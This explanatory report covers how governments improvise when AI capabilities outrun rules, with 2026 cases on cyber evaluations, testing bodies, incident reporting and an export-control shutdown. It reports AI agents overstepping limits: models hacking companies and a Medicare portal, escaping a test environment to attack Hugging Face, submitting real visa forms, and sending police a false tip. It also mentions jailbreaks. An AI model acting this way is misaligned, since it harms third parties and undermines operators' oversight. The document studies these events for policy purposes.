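# How regulators improvise when an unexpected capability jump outruns existing rules

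## Why regulators are caught without a rule

Governments control most risky technologies through rules written in advance. A drug needs approval before sale, and an airliner needs a certificate before it carries passengers. These rules depend on someone having roughly foreseen what the technology would do, and occasionally no one has. In 2018 a scientist in China announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. In June 2026 the US government used an existing law to issue an order against AI models made by Anthropic. A capability jump is a sudden rise in what a technology can do, or in what the public knows it can do, that the writers of existing rules did not foresee. Officials often improvise a response, designing it as they carry it out, without a plan or rule made for the case.

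### How an agency makes a rule

Rulemaking varies by country, but the US process is well documented. Congress passes a statute that gives an agency power over some subject, and the agency fills in the detail with regulations, which have the force of law. *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, divides the agency's work into three phases. In the first, staff identify a problem, gather information and write a concept document for their managers. In the second, they draft a proposed rule and analyse its likely effects. If the rule is significant, most agencies must send it to a unit of the White House budget office, which generally has 90 days to review it. The agency then publishes the proposal and invites public comments. In the third phase, staff answer the comments, revise the text, send it for review again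 if necessary and publish the final rule.

The rule usually takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 days for a major rule, which is roughly one with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more. Congress can vote to reject it, and people it harms can sue. A court can strike the rule down if the agency went beyond its statute, skipped a required step or failed to give adequate reasons, so agencies work hard to build a record that will survive a lawsuit.

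Estimates of how long rulemaking takes differ widely. GAO picked 16 significant rules at random from offices in four agencies and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. It warned that the sample does not represent all agencies or all rules. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) cites a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen of about two and a half years for an economically significant rule. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* gives a median of 401 days, with 46.3 percent of rulemakings taking less than a year.

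Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting point. Cato counts from the published proposal, Public Citizen from the rule's first listing on the government's regulatory agenda, and GAO from the start of work inside the agency. GAO's starting point is the relevant one for a capability jump, because the regulator begins with no concept document, no data and perhaps no staff who understand the technology. Officials told GAO that this early work has no fixed length and sometimes makes up a major portion of the process. Even by Cato's count, a typical rule arrives more than a year after the agency has worked out what it wants to propose.

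### Shortcuts for emergencies

US law lets agencies move faster in some cases. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute which sets out the steps above, an agency can skip the proposal and the comment period when it finds for "good cause" that they are impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It then usually issues an interim final rule and takes comments afterwards. The Act also exempts some rules, including those involving a military or foreign affairs function, and Congress can waive the comment requirement in a particular statute.

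Agencies use these shortcuts sparingly for large rules, except in a crisis. According to GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), agencies issued 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025, 128 of them without a prior proposal. Of those 128, 116 were interim final rules, and agencies cited good cause for 71 percent of these. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, agencies issued between three and ten major rules without a proposal each year. They issued 45 in 2020 and 24 in 2021, and the number then fell back. In moving faster, agencies also provided less analysis. Only a third of the interim rules for pandemic relief gave any information on economic effects, compared with 93 percent of the interim rules issued before the emergency.

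Good cause lets an agency skip a procedural step, but it does not give the agency power over something its statute leaves out. During the pandemic, the Small Business Administration issued 30 interim rules for the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent small firms money to cover wages. It could do so because Congress had just passed laws that set up the lending and waived the comment period. Without new laws like these, an agency facing a capability jump has only its standing authority, meaning the legal powers it held before the jump.

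### Three kinds of gap

Bennett Moses points out in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* that most technological developments require no change in the law. Murder is murder, for example, whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device. Dickinson (2026) goes further and argues that the best tools for governing new technology are the general principles of the common law, which judges have built up case by case. On this view, special statutes passed after public alarm entrench established firms, discourage experiment and prove brittle. This is a fair warning about haste, but common-law courts act mostly after someone has suffered harm, and a lawsuit is a poor remedy when the harm is irreversible or nobody can trace it to a defendant.

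When existing law falls short, the way it fails affects what officials can do next. Sometimes the current rules do not cover the innovation at all. Biber, Light and colleagues (2017), in *Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption*, reserve the word "gap" for this situation. An agency may then be unsure whether it is responsible. Crootof and Ard, in *Structuring Techlaw*, use the term "institutional uncertainty" for doubt about which body has the authority, competence and legitimacy to apply or update the law. They think any technology, old or new, can raise such doubts as people find different uses for it.

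In other cases a rule exists but does not fit. Everyone may agree that a rented room needs a safe way out in a fire. But as Biber and colleagues note, an inspection procedure that suits a 500-room hotel with full-time staff works badly for a homeowner with a day job who lets a spare bedroom ten days a year. AI law may develop a similar problem. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 single out some models by the computing power used to train them. If models start learning continually from use after release, Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, expects that figure to become a less reliable guide to what a model can do. An audit before release would also miss what the model learned later.

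A rule can also cover the case but prescribe too blunt a remedy. In 1958 the US Congress banned any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals. Scientists later learned that a large share of chemicals cause cancer in animals at very high doses, so the ban covered additives that posed only a trivial risk. Regulators tried to exempt those additives, but the courts refused because the statute made no exception for small risks. Congress did not narrow the law until 1996. Officials in this position can either do too much or do nothing, unless they can negotiate a softer remedy.

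### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it, which scholars call the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, gives nanotechnology as an example in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). Fifteen years earlier, he had taken part in discussions in which some people insisted that only binding law could govern the field, but in 2021 the United States still had no law specific to it.

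Regulators are caught without a rule partly because they write new rules slowly and partly because they neglect old ones. In *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, Thierer quotes Michael Huerta, then head of the US aviation regulator, who said in a 2016 speech on drones that innovation moves at the speed of imagination and government at "the speed of government." Thierer also cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that 68 percent of US federal regulations had never been updated and another 17 percent had been updated only once. Thierer favours lighter, less formal regulation, and these figures may overstate neglect, since a rule can go unchanged for decades because it works.

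Even a faster government would face a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote (quoted in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the car (recounted in Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, 1996). In 1908 it would have been easy to alter the design and use of cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Now everyone can see the effects, but so many other technologies depend on the car that changing it means changing them too.

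The Technology Liberation Front post treats the Collingridge dilemma as a restatement of the pacing problem, but the two only overlap, and they need different solutions. An agency could in principle solve a pacing problem by working faster. Speed would not solve the Collingridge dilemma, which concerns knowledge. A regulator who wrote a full code for the car in 1908 would have acted quickly but without knowing enough about the car's effects.

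*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that experience refutes the most extreme form of the dilemma. Regulators often brought pollution under control even when the technology was new, because scientists already understood how the materials it released behaved. Civil aviation stayed safe because a limited number of competent operators could build in layers of protection without fully understanding every way a system might fail. The article puts AI in a harder group, weakly defined technologies, where one name covers many activities with different risks and lawmakers can easily write rules that cover the wrong ones.

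A capability jump can produce both halves of the dilemma at once. If the new ability appears in a product that millions of people already use, regulators know as little about it as they would about a new invention, yet they cannot withdraw the product without disrupting everyone who depends on it.

### What counts as improvisation

*Organizational improvisation and organizational memory* (Moorman and Miner, 1998) defines improvisation by how close together in time an organisation designs an action and carries it out. *The Convergence of Planning and Execution*, also by Moorman and Miner, describes a common assumption in the field of marketing strategy that managers review the information, compose a plan and then execute it. When managers improvise, the interval between composing and executing shrinks, and at the limit they do both at once.

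A response can be fast without being improvised. A health ministry that follows its pandemic plan may act within hours, but someone wrote that plan years earlier. An agency that spends four years amending a rule is also adapting to new circumstances, but it too finishes the design before it enforces anything. Real cases tend to mix preparation and improvisation. The interim final rule was an old procedure when the pandemic began, but officials had to work out much of the rules' content as they issued them. Moorman and Miner propose that an organisation's existing skills and knowledge of facts affect how its improvisation turns out, so preparation still matters when officials improvise.

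### How to judge a response

Whether an improvised response was good depends on the harm it prevented, the burdens it imposed, its legality, and how easily officials could correct it.

Harm averted is the hardest to establish because it requires an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. In the 1970s scientists halted some early genetic-engineering experiments, assessed the danger and resumed under tighter laboratory rules. *Social Control of Technological Risks* says the absence of a catastrophe afterward may reflect good management or luck. The losses a regulator's action causes are somewhat easier to count, if the count includes users who lose a useful tool as well as the firms that sell it. Legality also matters in practice, because if an agency acts without authority, a court may undo the action after companies have already paid to comply, and the agency then has to start again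 with less time.

The fourth test comes from Collingridge, who thought that people who must decide in ignorance should prefer decisions that are easy to correct. Such decisions let them discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo its harm at little expense. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, stress his related advice to keep several technical options open so that society does not come to rely on one. Croy objects that flexibility costs money and that nobody can tell early on how much is worth buying. When a problem is urgent, a less flexible course may be more reasonable. The objection is partly right, but some forms of correction are cheap, such as setting a fixed date to review an emergency measure. Agencies do not always return to such measures unprompted. Of the 116 interim final rules that GAO examined in 2026, 64 had no later final rule.

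A response will rarely do well on all four counts. Marchant (2020), in *Governance of Emerging Technologies as a Wicked Problem*, argues that the governance of new technology has no single best solution, only a collection of second-best strategies. A response should therefore be judged against the other things officials could have done that week, rather than the rule they would have written with four years' notice.

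Biber and colleagues reduce a regulator's options to four: block the innovation, exempt it from regulation, apply the old rules to it, or write new ones. These options suit an agency that already understands the innovation and has time to choose. After a capability jump, officials often lack both, and they respond with different combinations of six moves. These are investigating the new capability, stretching an existing law to cover it, ordering a ban or a pause, summoning companies and making deals with them, issuing temporary rules, and hurriedly passing new laws or creating new bodies.

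## Finding out what the new capability is

Officials have to learn that a technology has changed, and judge by how much, before they can sensibly use any of the other moves. For an AI model, they have to ask what it can do, how reliably, who can use it and how soon rival models will match it. They can learn of a jump from a company's announcement, the press, a private briefing by the developer, tests in a government laboratory or legally required reports from companies. Governments used all of these channels to follow AI in 2026, and each one failed at some point.

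### Announcements and press reports

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company considered it too dangerous to release to the public. Anthropic offered it to selected partners through its Project Glasswing programme so that they could repair their own systems first. That month US officials met the heads of banks to discuss the model.

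An announcement reaches every government at once and for free, but a company has an interest in making its product sound formidable, and some commentators dismissed the warnings about Mythos as hype. People who had used the model provided better evidence, some of it collected by the blogger thezvi in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*. The developers of the Firefox browser reportedly used Mythos to fix more security bugs in April than in the previous 15 months combined. XBOW, a security company, found the model extremely strong at auditing source code, but less strong at confirming that a flaw could be exploited and prone to overstating the practical importance of what it found. These accounts made it hard to deny that capability had jumped. They were less informative about what an attacker could do, because the Firefox team knew its own browser and had built special software to direct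 the model.

Journalists sometimes reveal what a company has kept quiet. Fischer and Presta (2026) recount in *AI Goes Off Script* how Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, until the *Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment. Officials who rely on the press therefore learn only what reporters happen to find. Even a public event can need a long inquiry. In the flash crash of 2010, traders watched US share prices collapse and recover within minutes, but regulators took months to explain why.

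### Briefings from the developer

The developer usually knows about a new ability first, so governments seek pre-release access, which lets them test a model before it is offered to the public. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, had early access to Mythos Preview, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Gold reports in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that in the United States, Anthropic already had a voluntary testing agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department.

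Countries without such arrangements were in a weaker position. Germany was still moving to form its own institute when it demanded access to Mythos. thezvi suspected, without much confidence, that Anthropic was willing to grant it and that the US government was blocking it.

A briefing also lets the company decide what to tell, when and to whom. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents, an AI system that carries out tasks on computers by itself, had broken into the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare. Fischer and Presta say the company waited a month before telling the government, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its own investigation. Officials who have to contain a breach need an early account, even a rough one, more than they need a polished account later, though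 a company understandably wants its facts straight before it writes to a government.

### What the UK tests measured

AISI has tested the hacking ability of AI models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models on the same tasks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the two kinds of test AISI used. In one, a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73 percent of the time.

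A challenge like this tests one skill in isolation, whereas a real attack requires dozens of steps across several machines. AISI therefore also builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on another range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the systems that run industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary computing part of the range, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial machinery.

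The tests were easier than a real attack. AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. The ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended business systems once it had a way in, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. The tests may still have understated the danger, because AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes, and performance was still improving at that limit.

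Ten attempts is also a small sample, so a model that succeeds in 3 of 10 could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of improvement, since no model had finished that range before. AISI pointed out that a later version of the same model can perform differently without any new release. Wilf-Townsend's worry that an audit will miss what a model learns afterwards therefore already applies to ordinary updates by the developer.

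Testers can also run out of hard tasks. In March, METR, an independent evaluator, tested an early version of Mythos Preview to estimate its "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. The estimate, which thezvi quotes, was at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. This was at the upper end of what METR's tasks could measure. At an 80 percent success rate, the horizon was under four hours. Which figure matters depends on the use. A tool that works half the time may be enough for a criminal who can easily retry, but a hospital patching its systems needs something more dependable.

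### A US testing body told to step back

CAISI has a staff of roughly 30 and less than $15 million a year, according to Gold. The UK's institute, AISI, has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Transformer also looked at the documents developers publish about new models' abilities and risks. Those for Mythos, its public version Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This is an imperfect measure because some of CAISI's testing takes place in classified settings, but the difference is consistent with the gap in resources.

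The White House also restricted what CAISI could do with the resources it had. On 5 May CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a notice from NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI. The notice reported more than 40 evaluations so far, some of them on unreleased models, and described CAISI as the industry's main point of contact in government. CAISI deleted it a few days later. Sources told Gold that the White House had asked for the deletion because the notice would conflict with a planned executive order. The White House also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and barred it from meetings between agencies.

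In June officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the executive order took effect, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story summarised by Gizmodo. Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House asking it to allow publication where possible. He argued that open findings help outside researchers, and cited CAISI's work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. There is a case for keeping some results secret, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help attackers. But AISI published its scores for Mythos Preview without instructions for repeating the attacks, which suggests that a government can inform the public without giving attackers much help.

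CAISI's leadership was unstable too. In April the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). By November the office had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

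No one in the federal government is legally required to listen to CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department. The department used export controls, which require a licence to share sensitive technology with foreigners, to force Mythos and Fable offline. CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, but Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders.

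### Executive Order 14409

The planned order appeared on 2 June 2026 (full text in Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a system for assessing frontier models, the most capable AI models at the time.

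The agencies had to create a classified benchmark of hacking ability, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models cross it. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can use the framework to ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to the model, and help choose "trusted partners" who will receive it early. The order does not mention CAISI, although the agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through the head of NIST.

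The government's access lasts for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer could offer two days and still comply. The release to partners may also come well before the public launch. In a staged release like that of Mythos Preview, the government would get access before the companies in Project Glasswing.

Under a separate clause, this part of the order cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence or permit for new models. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one anyway, because the order relies on no statute that would support it and Congress had not passed a new law.

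Some observers doubt that government testing is voluntary in practice. Jessica Tillipman, whom thezvi quotes on CAISI's agreements, doubts that any developer uninterested in federal business would accept their terms. thezvi thinks companies also agree because the tests cause little delay, produce useful information and goodwill, and help prevent a compulsory regime. Either way, the arrangement depends on incentives that could change, and under it officials cannot test a model if the developer refuses.

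The agencies finished the framework by the deadline, a White House official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The White House did not plan to publish it and intended to share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared, and remained so on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), whose full title calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

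Most of what outsiders know about the Trump administration's AI framework comes from leaks. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) draws on accounts from people briefed on it. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, developers must limit their own employees' access to the model and keep detailed logs. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes the test more relevant but leaves less time to fix any problems found.

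The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. A company can't withdraw an open model after release as it could a closed one, because it can't recall the copies people have downloaded. By Collingridge's standard of easy correction, testing before release therefore matters most for open models. There may still be good reasons not to burden their developers, many of whom are small.

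### Reports that the law compels

All the arrangements so far depend on someone's willingness to talk. A government with the necessary power can instead make reporting a legal duty. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, had this power when automated driving spread faster than the rules for it. In June 2021 it issued Standing General Order 2021-01 to companies that make or operate vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. They had to report a crash if the system had been in use within the 30 seconds before it and the crash met one of several conditions, such as a death, an injury that needed hospital treatment or an air bag going off.

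Existing vehicle-safety law allowed the agency to demand information from manufacturers and to seek large daily fines from those that did not comply, so it needed no new statute or safety standard. In October 2023 a robotaxi operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. Cruise's first reports to the agency left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. The order does not require companies to report the total distance their vehicles travel, so the agency cannot turn the crash counts into accident rates.

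AI laws also impose reporting duties, but with different triggers.

| Reporting duty | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US road-safety order, 2021 | A crash soon after use of the automated system, with specified consequences | One day for serious crashes, extended to five in 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
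| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, from 2027 | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | A "serious incident" | Without undue delay |

A break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, tested these duties. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into the platform. OpenAI published a technical report and let METR investigate. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, voluntary investigations like this one yielded concrete lessons about building safer systems, but their limited scope left important questions open.

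A government could learn a great deal from the break-in about what AI agents can now do, but GovAI notes that California officials said it fell short of the state's reporting threshold. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition in any of the three state laws.

OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees powerful AI models. The AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, but it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack at all. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property. The attack on Hugging Face arguably led to none of these. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding. GovAI adds that EU rules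 do not require an independent investigation even after an incident is reported, and that developers have no duty to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

A reporting rule triggered by harm suits cars better than it suits AI. Regulators already know what cars can do and mainly want to count accidents, whereas a new AI ability may first appear in an event that injures nobody. GovAI therefore recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. This would produce more reports, many of them trivial, and a testing body of 30 people could struggle to read them.

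### The October notice

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed another harmless but informative incident. It had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had remained secure. Hoefer (2026) notes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

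The White House had just set up a task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force. It responded with a statement that all AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. Officials presented this as a national security obligation but specified no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notification. Yet the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It assigned Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to build a reporting system.

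The road-safety agency had issued its order under authority it already had, but Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires companies to report AI breakouts, so the October notice was closer to a strongly worded request. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may well comply, but officials would have trouble punishing one that did not.

The day after the meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance that made the request more precise. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instructions to do so, takes significant actions that compromise the limits or human oversight its operator has put in place. The definition applies even if nobody outside the company is affected, which removes the main defect of the state and EU definitions. The guidance also covers near misses, but it excludes cases in which an outsider causes the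 misbehaviour, for example by hiding malicious instructions in text the agent reads. Michael's reporting system is meant to be broader and to include jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

Even with better definitions, companies have reasons to keep quiet. Hoefer observes that a candid report sets out what failed and what the engineers knew at the time, which is evidence a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. On 12 November the task force tried to ease this fear by advising federal agencies to limit, for 12 months and perhaps longer, the liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, which relies on a single administration official. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) instead describes a discussion of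 how to encourage operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. The meeting may have covered both.

GovAI had recommended a trial of such protection in September, and the idea is reasonable. But advice to federal agencies does not bind state governments or private plaintiffs. The protection also gives a company little reason to report an incident it expects nobody to discover, because there is no federal penalty for staying silent. Liability relief would be a stronger incentive if it came with an enforceable duty to report.

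A company can't report something it hasn't noticed, whatever its duty or incentive to report. In July an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic didn't detect this until late September, and it told the police in early October. A deadline that runs from discovery, like California's 24-hour limit, would not have started for about two months. Developers that follow the federal guidance by keeping tamper-resistant logs and reconstructing what their agents did should find it easier to notice such incidents. Outside inspection could also help. On 3 December the task force and AI company leaders set an end-of-month deadline for hiring external safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), though the accord behind that deadline is not binding either.

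## Stretching an existing law to cover it

When officials think a new capability is dangerous but have no rule for it, they often look for an existing statute whose wording might cover it. They announce that the statute applies and act on that reading. A court or legislature can take years to confirm or reject it. Most companies comply in the meantime, because they may face fines or prosecution if they guess wrong about the law. An agency can therefore get much of what it wants from an interpretation that no judge has reviewed.

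In 2023, Italy's privacy regulator used general data-protection law against ChatGPT. Regulators can act quickly this way because they only need to reinterpret a power they already have. How well the new interpretation holds up depends largely on how closely the law's wording fits the new technology, as two American cases show.

### Digital tokens and orange groves

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as software on Ethereum, a shared digital ledger. In the spring of 2016 its creators sold about 1.15 billion tokens for about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency. Token holders could vote on which projects to fund, and they would share in any returns. That June an attacker exploited a flaw in the code and diverted about a third of the ether.

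No US statute mentioned digital tokens. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had power only over securities, which a seller must register with it unless an exemption applies. But the Securities Act of 1933 lists "investment contracts" as securities without defining them, and the Supreme Court had defined them broadly in *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* (1946). The Howey company sold strips of a Florida orange grove, mostly to visitors who knew nothing about farming, and offered to tend the trees and sell the fruit for them. The deals were written as land sales, but the Court held that they were investment contracts because the buyers had invested money in a common enterprise and expected profits from the efforts of others.

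In July 2017 the SEC published a report that applied each element of the Howey test to The DAO. Buyers had invested money, since ether has value and the investment need not be cash. There was a common enterprise, because the fund pooled the ether. Buyers expected profits, because the promoters had told them that the projects could earn a return. The fourth element, that the profits come from the efforts of others, was harder to establish because token holders could vote. The SEC concluded that the votes gave them little real control. Slock.it, the German company behind the fund, had picked "curators" who decided which proposals could go to a vote, and the thousands of holders were scattered and mostly anonymous, so any profit would depend on the work of Slock.it and the curators.

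The SEC charged nobody over The DAO, but used the report to warn the market how it read the law before enforcing that reading. This was a modest stretch, because the Court had deliberately made the Howey test flexible enough to cover new schemes. Even so, firms argued for years about the test's limits. In 2023 a federal judge in New York ruled that the company Ripple had sold investment contracts when it sold its token directly to institutions, but not when it sold the same token to anonymous buyers on exchanges. Within weeks another judge in the same court rejected that distinction in a different case.

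### Registering hobby drones

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied on a law that fit its problem less well. In December 2015, with many Americans about to receive drones for Christmas, it ordered hobbyists to register any drone weighing more than 250 grams and pay a $5 fee. It issued this as an interim final rule, citing good cause for skipping public comment. Federal law had long required owners to register aircraft, but the FAA had never applied the requirement to model planes. The agency now argued that a drone was an aircraft and that it was merely ending its past leniency.

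But in 2012 Congress had barred the FAA from issuing "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". John Taylor, a hobbyist, sued without a lawyer, and in May 2017 a federal appeals court struck down the registration rule for hobbyists in *Taylor v. Huerta*. The judges accepted that registration might be good policy, but held that only Congress could lift the ban. Congress did so that December in its annual defence bill, and the registration requirement returned.

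The FAA's mistake did little harm because the fee was small, the agency offered refunds, and Congress settled the matter within seven months. Stretching a law can do far more harm when it takes away a product people already depend on.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing. According to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government several times that it planned to release Fable, and the government had not objected.

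On Thursday evening Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable. By Friday morning the matter had reached the White House chief of staff. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) describes three calls that day between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and about half a dozen senior officials, including the Treasury and Commerce secretaries. The officials wanted Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow and that the officials had misunderstood it.

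Press accounts often mention a 90-minute deadline. According to Axios' source at Anthropic, the government set it in a 1 p.m. phone call, telling the company to take down both models because of a "national security threat" but giving no details. The written order arrived only at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed the order, which required Anthropic, until further notice, to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. In export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so the order covered a French bank, a Canadian programmer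 living in Ohio and many of Anthropic's own staff.

The order did not forbid Americans to use the models, but to be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both off for everyone, as it announced that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It explained on 30 June, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The order also took effect at once, and the company faced prosecution if it let the wrong person in. These constraints could explain the total shutdown, though Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that it may also have served a political purpose. With a week's notice, Anthropic could perhaps have kept the models running for business customers willing to vouch for their staff.

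According to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, the US government used export controls for the first time to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Politicians in Britain and France described hospitals and companies losing a tool overnight because of a decision in Washington, and some renewed calls for European countries to build their own models.

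### How an "is informed" letter works

Export control normally operates through published rules. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of sensitive goods, software and technology, and companies check it to see whether they need a licence for a particular buyer. The bureau can also require a licence without changing the list. Its regulations let it "inform" a single company by letter that a transaction now needs a licence because it carries a specified risk, such as helping a foreign weapons programme. The requirement begins when the company receives the letter, without a proposal or public comment, and the bureau does not publish the letter.

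The bureau has used these letters mainly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. In August 2022, for example, it sent them to the chip designers Nvidia and AMD, and that October it issued a general rule covering similar chips from any company. Such letters often precede public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. They also tend to name particular customers or destinations, whereas the order to Anthropic covered the whole world.

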